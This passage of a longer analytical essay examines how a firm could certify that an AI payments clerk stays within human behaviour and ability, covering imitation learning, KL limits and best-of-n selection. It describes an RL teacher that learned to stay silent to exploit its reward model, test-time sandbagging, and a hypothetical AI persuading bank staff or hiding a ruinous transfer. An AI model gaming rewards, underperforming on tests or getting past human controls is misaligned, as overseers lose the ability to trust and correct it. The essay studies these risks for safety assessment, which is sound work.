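Ross and Bagnell proposed training the imitator over several rounds, gradually handing control from the expert to the imitator, and tested this on a racing game and on Mario Bros. In a later method called DAgger, the imitator acts and the expert says what she would have done in each situation that results. According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), the number of records needed then grows in proportion to T instead of T², provided that an expert who takes over after a wrong action can repair most of the damage. That condition holds when a player can steer a racing car back onto the track, but not when a clerk faces an irreversible transfer, so the improved guarantee doesn't extend to the event this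 firm fears most.

Foster and colleagues also found that ordinary training does better than the T² bound suggests. They studied imitators trained with the usual logarithmic penalty. Suppose that the developers choose from N candidate policies, that one of these is exactly the human's, and that n recorded series of actions are available. Then, with confidence 1 − δ:

D² ≤ 2 · ln(N/δ) / n

D is the Hellinger distance between the imitator and the human over the whole series. It compares the square roots of probabilities, which makes it stricter about rare events than total variation distance. For any event E:

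√P_AI(E) ≤ √P_human(E) + D

The length of the series doesn't appear in the limit on D. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't widen the gap between imitator and expert either. But if the expert's choices vary, as clerks' choices do, and every action counts toward the total score, the number of records needed can grow with T².

The formula gives the number of records the firm would need. Suppose each recorded series contains a million actions, as many as the trusted clerk with the clean record took in 20 years. If human clerks cause one disaster per billion actions, 0.1% of their series contain one. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, D² is at most 33.6/n. To be 95% confident that the AI clerk causes a disaster in no more than 0.4% of its series, four times the human rate, the firm needs about 33,600 recorded series, or 33.6 billion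 human actions.

It is also unlikely that any list of candidate policies includes a real clerk's. For example, she may hold back a payment because the supplier sounded nervous on the phone, while the records show only that she phoned. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the true policy is missing from the list. Suppose the best available candidate has a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the human over the whole series. Ordinary training may then choose a candidate whose squared distance is of the order of ε² times the length of the series. If ε² is one in a million and the series has a million actions, the limit is useless to the assessor.

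Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every training method that adds up a separate penalty for each step can have this problem. A different method could avoid it in principle but takes too much computation to be practical. They also show that, for the simplified models they analysed, no fast algorithm can avoid the growth altogether if a standard assumption from cryptography holds.

Errors can compound even faster in machines that choose from a continuous range, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitator's error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves and the expert behaves smoothly and predictably. In one simulation, a controller that did nothing ended up closer to the expert than any of the trained imitators.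 Imitators that committed to several actions at a time did better than those that chose one at a time. The paper also proves that simple imitation works if the expert's demonstrations are varied enough. A car trained to copy careful drivers might not get that variety, since their demonstrations may seldom include a skid.

### Why a KL limit around an imitator can fail

These results concern systems that only imitate. If the firm also trains the AI clerk to earn a high score, the firm might limit KL(AI‖base), the AI clerk's divergence from a base policy. The base policy is normally a learned imitator, because nobody can write down the human's true policy. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2024 that this substitution can make the limit ineffective. Because KL limits don't combine like distances, a system and the human can both be close to the same imitator while the system is infinitely far from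 the human. Cohen and colleagues use their main theorem to explain why this might happen in new situations.

The theorem uses an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that might describe the clerks' behaviour. Each program starts with a weight that is halved for every extra bit in its length. The imitator then adjusts the weights according to how well each program predicts the clerks' records, and acts on the weighted average of the programs' predictions. This is a form of Solomonoff induction, which no real computer can carry out exactly.

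Any program that predicts the clerks well can be altered so that, from the first invoice in Swiss francs onwards, it does whatever earns the highest score. If the firm has never received such an invoice, the altered program predicts the records exactly as well as the original, so it gets less weight than the original only because it is longer.

Suppose the instruction takes 300 bits, about 38 characters of text. The altered program then keeps at least one part in 2^300 (about 10^90) of the original's weight. The same is true for every program in the imitator's collection, so after the first invoice in Swiss francs, the imitator assigns the score-maximising plan a probability of at least roughly 1 in 2^300. A system that follows the plan with certainty is therefore at most about 300 · ln 2 ≈ 208 nats from the imitator.

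A probability of one in 10^90 is harmless in a pure imitator. But a system trained to earn a high score can imitate the clerks perfectly until the invoice arrives, using none of its KL allowance, and then switch to the plan. If the faulty accounting software rewards ruinous transfers, the plan is to send one. The limit prevents this only if it is below the KL divergence the switch adds. Over a million actions, an allowance of 208 nats averages only 0.0002 nats per action.

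Collecting more records hardly helps. Once the firm has received an invoice in Swiss francs and the clerks have handled it normally, the records rule out the instruction about Swiss francs, but other simple events still haven't happened, such as the ten-billionth payment. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of an event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The firm therefore can't loosen its KL limit much as its records accumulate.

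The argument depends on three further assumptions. The system has to be good enough at optimising to find the plan, the highest-scoring behaviour has to be harmful, and the imitator has to assign some probability to simple behaviour that people would never show. The third is the hardest to judge for a neural network, which has no list of programs.

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* is much more favourable about KL penalties that keep a system close to a learned imitator. In tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps, such a penalty lets a system find a high-scoring policy with fewer trials, and the number of trials falls in proportion to the number of human demonstrations. The two results are compatible because this paper measures success by the score itself, while the payments firm wants the limit to protect it when the score is wrong.

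### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real language model leaves this kind of opening, using Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model trained only to predict text. In a simulated conversation, Mixtral wrote a student's lines and a system trained by reinforcement learning wrote a teacher's. Another program rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Mixtral was also the teacher's base policy, and the researchers allowed the teacher a total KL divergence from it of either 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

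With 20 nats, the teacher learned to produce empty turns, and the student then gave empty replies. The rating program scored an empty reply as neutral, so each one earned 0.5. Empty turns are short, so many fit into one conversation, and the teacher switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more.

The first few empty turns used up much of the allowance because a silent teacher is improbable under Mixtral. But after several empty turns, Mixtral predicted more of them, so further ones used almost none of it. An allowance of 10 nats wasn't enough for the teacher to make the change in spacing or ensure that the student stayed silent, but the teacher still used nearly all of it to move toward silence, with moderate success.

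GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations and chose the untrained Mixtral teacher over the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of cases and over the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%. It chose the 10-nat teacher over the 20-nat teacher in 82.3%. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the total allowance, the share of empty turns stayed about the same for the 10-nat teachers and rose for the 20-nat teachers.

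A behaviour 10 nats from the base policy is one it would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the teacher was more than 10 nats from real people even though it stayed within 10 nats of the base policy. They didn't check this against records of real teachers.

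The experiment was small. The researchers trained seven teachers and discarded one of the four with 10 nats because it hadn't learned to earn nearly as much reward as the others. That is reasonable in a study of well-optimised systems, but it leaves only six teachers. The conversation didn't include an unprecedented event, and the silent teacher did no serious harm. Silence was both simple and well rewarded, so the experiment doesn't test the theoretical claim that high-scoring plans tend to be simple. It does support the claim that a text predictor can leave enough probability on simple, unhumanlike behaviour for an optimiser to exploit. This gives the payments firm a reason not to assume that limiting a system's KL divergence from its imitator also limits how far the system can diverge from its clerks.

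### An imitator that asks for help

The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* handles new situations differently. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its serious candidate models of the human assigns to it. With the remaining probability, called the query probability θ, it asks the human. The imitator ranks its models by weight, and a model is a serious candidate if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number chosen in advance.

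Suppose three models of the clerks have fitted the records so far, and then the first invoice in Swiss francs arrives. Model C includes the instruction to empty the account. With α = 0.001, all three are serious candidates.

| Action | Model A (weight 60%) | Model B (weight 39%) | Model C (weight 1%) | Weighted average | Cautious imitator at first | Cautious imitator without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
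| Pay | 70% | 40% | 0% | 57.6% | 0% | 40% |
| Phone the supplier | 25% | 50% | 0% | 34.5% | 0% | 25% |
| Pass to a manager | 5% | 10% | 0% | 6.9% | 0% | 5% |
| Send a ruinous transfer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask a human | – | – | – | – | 100% | 30% |

An imitator that used the weighted average would ruin the firm 1% of the time. The cautious imitator asks a human, who pays, phones or passes the invoice on. Model C had given all three actions probability zero, so it is ruled out. At the next such invoice, the imitator asks only 30% of the time. Including a wrong model therefore mainly leads to extra questions, but leaving out the right model is dangerous.

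If the true human policy is among the serious candidates, there is a simple limit on every action. Let p be the human's probability of taking it. The imitator can choose the action itself, with probability at most p, because it uses the lowest of several numbers and p is one of them. Or it can ask, with probability θ, and the human then takes the action with probability p. Together:

P_AI(action) ≤ p + θ · p = (1 + θ) · p

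If Model A is correct, for instance, the imitator's total probability of paying is 40% + 30% · 70% = 61%, well below the 91% limit.

Since θ can't exceed 1, no single action is more than twice as probable as it would be with the human in charge. For a disaster that takes only one action, this is the behavioural bound with c = 2, and it holds in both new and familiar situations. A KL limit around an ordinary imitator provides no comparable bound. But the bound is relative to the human rate, and nobody knows how often the clerks would send a ruinous transfer when faced with a new kind of forgery.

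For disasters that depend on many actions, the factors multiply. Over a whole series, the ratio is at most:

(1 + θ₁) · (1 + θ₂) · … · (1 + θ_T) ≤ e^(θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_T)

If the query probabilities add up to at most 10 on every path events could take, the ratio is at most e^10, or about 22,000. An event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the human then has a chance of at most about 2 in 100,000 under the imitator. The assessor must add to this the chance that the true policy drops out of the serious candidates at some point. Cohen and colleagues prove that this chance is at most α divided by the weight the imitator initially gave the true policy. If α is a millionth of that weight, the possibility of dropping out adds at most one in a million.

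A total of 10 means the imitator asks for help about ten times over the whole period. The theory limits only the expected sum of θ³, so the total number of questions can still grow without end, even though the imitator asks less and less often. If θ were 1/√t at action t, the cubes would never add up to more than about 2.6, yet the AI clerk would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million actions. In the travel agent simulation, the imitator asked about 487 questions per run, which puts the limit on the ratio between 10^146 and 10^211. No client left, so the method performed far better than this limit guarantees.

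### The Preserving Unlikeliness theorem

Cohen and colleagues' general result, which they call the Preserving Unlikeliness theorem, doesn't require a limit on questions along every path. Let h be the probability that a bad event happens within t actions if the human does everything. The probability that it happens under the imitator while the true policy remains a serious candidate is at most:

t²S / [ln(t²S / (27h)) − 3 · ln ln(1 + t^(2/3) · S^(1/3) / (3h^(1/3)))]³

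Here S = A · (24/w + 12) / α³, where A is the number of possible actions and w is the initial weight of the true policy. The limit approaches zero as h does, but extremely slowly, because h appears only inside logarithms. The theorem limits only the average number of questions, and a very rare event might be a case in which the imitator asks for far longer than usual.

The theorem's constants make its numerical limits useless. The travel agent simulation had 17 possible actions, 531,441 models and α = 10^−14. If every model starts with equal weight, S is about 2 · 10^50. Over the 32,768 steps of a run, the limit on the bad event's probability falls below 100% only if h is less than about 10^(−2.7 · 10^19), a decimal point followed by about 27 billion billion zeros. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α³ unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof could remove it. They suggest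 starting with a long period in which the human does all the work, which would usually raise the weight of the true policy and allow a larger α.

The theorem shows that an imitator can keep very unlikely events unlikely in a world that never resets. For a certificate, though, the assessor would do better to use the factor of 2 for each action, or to record the query probabilities and calculate the product.

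Both assume that the true human policy is among the models from the start, the same assumption that a clerk's reaction to a nervous voice would break. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is infeasible in many settings. They think the imitator would plausibly still be safe if the best available approximation to the human rarely caused bad events, but they don't prove it.

The theorem also requires that nothing depends on who chose each earlier action. A fraudster who could see which payments the AI clerk had approved by itself might target that kind of payment. The human's behavior must not change either. A human clerk who gets only the AI clerk's strangest invoices all day may tire or start approving them without thinking, and so lose the caution the certificate relies on.

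### Making the cautious imitator practical

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues proposed using the cautious imitator as the base policy for systems trained to earn a high score. Since the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does, any system within b nats of it is also within b nats of the human. This solves the problem with unprecedented events, again provided that the true policy is a serious candidate. The proposal doesn't make KL divergence stricter, so the firm would still need an extremely small allowance. The system must also be free to decline to act, because if the models disagree completely, every action is infinitely far from the base policy.

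They reported no experiment for this proposal. They wrote that it was an open question how to approximate the cautious imitator with a reasonable amount of computation, and no leading language model had been trained in this way. One difficulty is that the list of serious candidates can contain up to 1/α models. That limit is large because α has to be well below the true policy's initial weight, which is tiny if the list of possibilities is broad enough to include a real person.

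Developers could instead train several networks and have the system ask for help when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues describe similar earlier experiments. Menda and colleagues (2019) had an imitator hand control to the demonstrator when an ensemble of networks disagreed enough. Zhang and Cho (2017) trained a simulated driver that asked for help when a separate program predicted a large error. Both methods made the imitator safer, but the experiments used environments that restart after a crash.

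A few networks trained on the same clerks' records may also all agree and be wrong. If five networks have learned that invoices with a correct order number are genuine, all five will classify a forgery that has one as genuine, and the AI clerk will pay it without asking anybody. Cohen and colleagues (2024) call ensembles a possible step in the right direction, but hesitate to endorse them where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the important possibilities.

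A firm could probably handle the number of questions. In the travel agent simulation, the imitator asked in about 1.5% of steps. At that rate, an AI clerk taking a million actions a day would ask about 15,000 questions. If each human clerk can handle 200 payments a day, answering them would take 74 clerks, compared with 5,000 to process all the payments without the AI. The questions should also become rarer over time. But the clerks would have to answer before the money moved, so a firm that wanted payments to go out at night would need some of them on the night shift.

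## Checking ability as well as behaviour

A human clerk who takes over from the AI clerk at night can judge the payments it has made, but not what else it could have done. The owners may also want the capability bound, so that they know the AI can't do anything their clerks couldn't. But a system that writes and decides like a clerk may still have abilities that a clerk lacks.

### Predicting people and being one

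Developers begin building a language model by training it to predict the next token in text that people wrote. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that this training doesn't limit the model to those people's abilities, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose someone posts a list in which each line gives a large number, followed by the two prime numbers that multiply to make it. The writer chose two primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A reader who has to predict the primes from the product must factorise it, and for large enough primes nobody knows a practical way to do that. Similarly, researchers writing the results section of a scientific paper report what they saw, but a reader who wanted to predict that section would have to know how the experiment would turn out.

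Yudkowsky applies the same argument to mistakes. A person makes errors without trying, but predicting exactly which ones she will make requires understanding her very well. An actress who understood her that well could reproduce her errors without being as prone to them. The payments firm's AI clerk was trained on many people's records, so it has learned to predict both beginners who pay forged invoices and veterans who spot them. If it pays a forged invoice as a beginner would, the assessor can't conclude that it was unable to recognise the forgery.

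Most of the people who replied to Yudkowsky accepted that prediction has no ceiling at human level, but they disagreed about what this means for real models. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what people would say, or by predicting what they would say. For example, a model could forecast a news story directly, or write out the steps a person would take to forecast it and reach that person's conclusion. If the second method works better, a good part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning.

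Christiano also imagined a game of rock paper scissors where each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a program can win a third of its games without breaking it. The difficulty of doing a task perfectly is therefore little evidence of the ability of a system that does it far from perfectly.

Another researcher, Jan Kulveit, objected that human brains also learn by predicting their next sensory input. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the same comparison. In his view, what matters is how a system uses its limited computing power. Going through the same faulty reasoning as a person is often the least computationally demanding way to predict that person's systematic errors, and random errors aren't worth the effort of predicting.

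I think Christiano and Kulveit are right that the training task alone doesn't tell us how able a model will be.

But the firm needs a positive reason to believe that its model stopped at human level, and training on human text doesn't provide one. One later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the question academic by 2024, because developers no longer train models only to predict human text. Much of the extra training rewards good performance directly, which makes a ceiling at human level even less likely.

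### People against models at guessing the next word

Experiments show that prediction and writing are separate abilities. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested how well 60 people could guess each next token in passages of web text. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, then a leading model, was right 56% of the time, and even the smallest model in the comparison beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. Seven people who made more than 500 guesses each scored between 26% and 32%.

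Part of the gap may arise because people are unfamiliar with how models split text into tokens. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. In a second experiment, people saw two possible next tokens and estimated how likely each was to be the real one. They did worse than a small version of GPT-2, though Shlegeris and colleagues suspect this is partly because people are bad at giving precise probabilities.

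The same people could write more coherent text than GPT-2, because a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. Anyone who judged GPT-2 by its writing would have thought it less able than a person and missed that it was better at prediction. Being better at prediction doesn't make GPT-2 dangerous. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that models may predict better than people by storing more general knowledge, and may still be poor at planning.

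As a model passes human ability, its score for humanlikeness may fall or rise, depending on the measure. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that as models have become better at predicting the next word, they have become worse at explaining how people read. They attribute this to the models' vast training data and superior memory. But *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares models' predictions with the words people guess, and finds that larger models match people better.

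*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests predicting people and winning against them as separate abilities. In one of its games, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the group's average wins. A program that expects an average of 45 can pass for a typical player by picking 45, or try to win by picking 30. Someone who had only seen it pick 45 wouldn't know that it could also play to win.

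### How an imitator can beat everyone it copied

An imitator can also exceed the people it learned from without any hidden knowledge. Suppose three clerks judge whether an invoice is genuine, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 · 0.6² · 0.4 = 0.648

With 101 such clerks, the majority is right about 98% of the time. An imitator that learns how the clerks voted and answers at random in the same proportions is right only 60% of the time. If it instead always gives the more common answer, it is right about 98% of the time, even though none of the clerks it learned from is right more than 60% of the time.

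Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, a model chooses each answer with the probability it has learned. Lower temperatures favour the most likely answer, usually by raising each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and rescaling the results to add up to one. An answer with a 60% probability at temperature 1 rises to 69% at temperature 0.5 and 98% at temperature 0.1.

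Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this on chess. They trained models on games from the website Lichess, using only players rated below a certain limit. The training data included moves and results but no ratings or rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the first. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000.

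These ratings are indirect. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, rather than against the people it had learned from. The researchers had estimated Stockfish's own Lichess ratings from games against other programs.

The improvement came mostly from a few positions in each game. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and because different players blunder differently, the most common move tends to be sound. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues think its training games were too uniform, and in common positions these players' moves did vary less. If they are right, an AI clerk trained on a few careful clerks who all work alike would gain less from this effect than one trained on the whole profession.

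They also prove two results about an idealised imitator with unlimited data. If it reproduces its experts' choices in their original proportions, its average score can't exceed the best expert's, because its score is an average of theirs. But if each expert is good at one kind of problem and guesses at the others, an imitator at low temperature can beat them all. It then combines the skills of many people in one system, like the composite champion in the earlier discussion of "any human".

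In the replies to Yudkowsky, a commenter called titotal predicted that a model trained on human games would learn human chess and lose badly to Stockfish. The chess models did outplay the humans whose games they were trained on, but the one trained on players rated up to 1000 remained weaker than Stockfish at level 1, the easiest setting in the study. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. Majority voting can also reduce accuracy. If 101 clerks each independently had a 40% chance of recognising a new kind of forgery, the majority would recognise it about 2% of the time.

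More recent evidence suggests that general-purpose models also favour typical answers. Huang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that the general-purpose ones tended to underestimate how much people's responses vary, but predicted the average response more accurately than models trained specifically on behavioural data. Favouring typical answers helped the chess models, but this finding doesn't show that general-purpose models give better answers than people.

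A behavioural bound on single actions may not catch the change. An AI clerk that judges invoices correctly 98% of the time is only about 1.6 times as likely to be right on any one invoice as a human clerk who is right 60% of the time. But the AI would get ten invoices in a row right about 82% of the time, while the human would do so about 0.6% of the time. The firm would welcome this accuracy, but it would not want the AI to combine, in the same way, what different clerks know about which payments nobody checks.

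### Ordinary messages with a more than human effect

The AI clerk also writes to suppliers, the bank and its own manager. A firm that requires a second signature relies on clerks being unable to persuade the manager to sign whatever they want, so the assessor should also consider the AI's ability to persuade.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

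| Human persuaders | Number of people | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning elite debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human debaters, who included four world champions, had strong incentives to do well. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by one point, which could have been due to chance. The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, four points below the AI systems' average in the first two experiments.

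In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The AI used familiar kinds of arguments, but many more of them than the debaters did. It wrote an average of 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore restricted the same models to roughly the debaters' length and pace. Checkable claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and the restricted AI tied with the coached debaters. Participants also rated it 7.5 points more humanlike than the unrestricted version.

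That tie matters for the payments firm because a system writing messages of human length at human speed was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and had about twice the effect of ordinary people. If the reference population is ordinary clerks, such a system breaks the capability bound, and the length and timing of its messages would not reveal this.

The participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was also almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

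Five to ten months later, the shift produced by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, the shift produced by humans was no longer detectable, and neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. But a manager has to stay persuaded only until she approves the payment, so this fading is a weak reason for caution. A better reason is that all the conversations were by text between strangers. A manager who has worked with a human clerk for years might trust him more than any AI system, and experienced negotiators or salespeople might do better than the people in these experiments.

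### The least and the most a system can do

A system that passes a capability test can do the task, but one that fails may still be able to do it with a different prompt, settings or tools. A test score is therefore a lower limit on ability, while the capability bound requires an upper limit.

Small changes can raise a model's score considerably. The right prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test. In the persuasion experiments, removing the restrictions on length and speed increased the same models' effect by 4.2 points, or more than 40%. An assessor who tested only the restricted version and added a 10% safety margin would have set the upper limit far too low. In the chess study, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%, without further training.

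Further training can reveal abilities a model already has or add new ones. Huang and colleagues found that training language models on varied behavioural data could improve both how well they predict individuals and how closely they match whole populations. Tools can also extend what a model can do. A model that makes mistakes in long calculations can run a calculator program, and one that doesn't know who owns a supplier can look it up in a company register. An intruder who steals the AI clerk's underlying model can supply whatever tools the assessor left out.

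A system may also perform below its ability when tested, so even a thorough test can give too low a figure.

Trying many prompts without success is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose the assessor makes 1,000 independent attempts to get working attack code from the AI clerk's model, and all of them fail. By the rule of three, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, an intruder who made another 1,000 attempts of the same kind would have a 95% chance of at least one success. A more skilled intruder could also try other kinds of attempts.

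Test scores can underestimate both human and AI ability. Underestimating human ability only makes the cap stricter, so the only difficulty is that the AI system may be more capable than its score shows. When trying to prove that a system exceeds all humans, the difficulty is instead that humans may be more capable than their scores show, which is why Hackenburg and colleagues can claim only that AI beat the experts they tested.

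The assessor could certify only that nobody who spends up to a stated amount on prompting, training and tools will get the system past the human limit. To support this claim, the testers would have to work at least as hard as the intruders the firm fears, with comparable skill and access, and leave a generous margin. The certificate would also need an expiry date, because someone may discover a better method after the test and use it on a stolen copy of the model.

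### Whether ability matters if behaviour is bounded

One could reply that the firm need only care what the AI clerk does, not what it can do. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argued similarly that even a model with implausibly great abilities would use them only to predict text. Text that manipulated people into handing over the world would be a prediction error, he wrote, because none of the people the model was predicting would have written it. Another commenter answered that this assumes training has produced a system that does what its developers intended. The first agreed that nobody could guarantee this, but said the opposite wasn't guaranteed either.

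The reply is logically correct. If the behavioural bound holds, it limits the AI clerk's disasters, including those caused by persuasion, whatever else the system could do. If the AI clerk's whole conversations, including their timing, had the same distribution as a human clerk's, they would have the same effect on the manager. A very persuasive system has to differ somewhere, for instance by always sending the kind of message that a person would think of one time in a thousand. The ratio for that message would be 1,000, and a strict enough bound would rule it out, even if a score for style didn't.

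But the firm has only evidence for a bound, not a proof, and the AI's abilities determine what happens if that evidence is misleading. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the certificate is wrong and the AI clerk will at some point attempt a ruinous transfer. If the AI has only a clerk's abilities, the bank might stop 99 such attempts in 100, which leaves a 0.05% risk of ruin. If it can talk the bank's staff into releasing half of these transfers, the risk is 2.5%, or 50 times as high.

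The bound also applies only to the system the assessor tested. If an intruder gives the underlying model new instructions or trains it further, the behavioural certificate no longer covers it, but the model keeps most of its abilities.

A system's ability also affects which disasters the assessor has to consider. If the certificate covers a list of bad events, the assessor will probably compile it from what dishonest or careless clerks have done. No clerk has ever rewritten the bank's software to hide a missing payment, so the list may leave that out. The omission would be harmless unless the system could do this, in which case the firm would need to define the bad event by its outcome, such as any irreversible loss large enough to ruin the firm, whatever the cause.

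The firm can rely less on a capability bound if it guards the model against theft, prevents outsiders from changing the model's instructions, and gives the model access only to the systems its job requires. These precautions limit what the AI clerk can reach, but it still has to write to the manager, and her approval is one of the controls it might be capable enough to overcome.

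## Accounting for speed, copies and selection

Suppose the AI clerk writes to the manager no more persuasively than a human clerk would. It could still write 1,000 versions of a request for her approval, have another program predict her reaction to each, and send only the most promising one. A human clerk could have written the request she receives. But no clerk writes 1,000 drafts of an email, which would take a month of working days at ten minutes each. A system as a whole can therefore exceed human limits even if a person could have taken each of its actions.

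### Choosing the best of many humanlike proposals

Developers call this method best-of-n sampling. The system draws n proposals from a base policy, a program scores them, and the system uses the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove a limit on how far this moves the system from its base policy:

KL(best of n‖base) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

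For n = 1,000, the limit is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which earlier researchers had treated as the exact divergence, can be far too high. If the base policy has only two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many answers the system draws. An assessor who uses the formula may therefore overestimate the divergence but will not underestimate it.

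Selection also makes any proposal at most n times as probable, because a proposal can win only if it is among the n drafts.

Neither number measures how good the winning draft is. Suppose the quality of human drafts and the AI clerk's drafts follows the same normal distribution, and the scoring program ranks drafts perfectly.

| Drafts per decision | Limit on KL divergence | Average quality of the chosen draft, in standard deviations above the human mean |
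|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nats | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 nats | 4.9 |

Only about one human draft in 1,700 is as good as the average winner out of 1,000. Yet picking that winner uses 5.9 nats, well within the 10 nats that Cohen and colleagues gave their simulated teacher for a conversation as the smaller of its allowances. Ten nats is enough to pick the best of about 60,000 complete conversations. Selecting in stages needs fewer drafts. A system that picks the best of ten at each of three stages writes only 30 partial drafts but can make a particular finished text 1,000 times as probable.

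The divergence is much larger with the human distribution first. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a limit of n − 1 − ln n, which is 992 nats for 1,000 drafts. The limit is so high because the system almost never sends the mediocre drafts that people send most of the time. An assessor who could judge quality would notice this after a few emails, but one who measured only sentence length and politeness might not.

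Scores are unlikely to rank drafts perfectly. If they have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, and both follow normal distributions, the average gain from choosing the best-scoring of 1,000 drafts is 1.6 standard deviations, half the gain from perfect ranking. Selection also can't add anything missing from the drafts. If a clerk would produce working attack code once in a billion attempts, choosing the best of 1,000 attempts will yield working code at most one time in a million.

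If the faulty accounting software gives the ruinous transfer the highest score, however, selection raises its probability from one in a billion to almost one in a million, the same worst case as for a quantilizer with q = 0.001. The firm should then expect a disaster every day. If the software ranks the transfer last, selection practically eliminates it. So the certificate has to cover the software as well as the AI clerk, and state how many drafts the clerk may write.

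### Faster, more numerous or better

The AI clerk can produce its 1,000 drafts by writing very fast or by having 1,000 copies write one each. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats speed and number as separate ways to exceed human intelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary, defines a speed superintelligence as one that does what a human does, but faster, and a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster at the ones they can.

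Having more people is not a perfect substitute for having faster ones. The summary gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side would be only a little faster than one. Adding people works best when a task can be divided into independent parts.

People disagree about whether speed or copies can substitute for quality of thought. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* argues that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, because Einstein was thinking at a different level. A commenter replies that human-level minds might succeed if they were organised cleverly enough. The disagreement matters little for the payments firm, because an AI clerk could empty an account without thinking at Einstein's level.

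Speed is dangerous to the firm mainly because people need time to carry out its controls. Suppose someone reconciles the accounts every evening, and a dishonest clerk starts adding $50 to each payment and diverting the difference. At 200 payments a day, he takes $10,000 before anyone can notice. An AI clerk making a million payments a day would take $50 million, even though each payment looks exactly like the dishonest clerk's and the system is no cleverer than he is.

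### Half a million lines in eleven days

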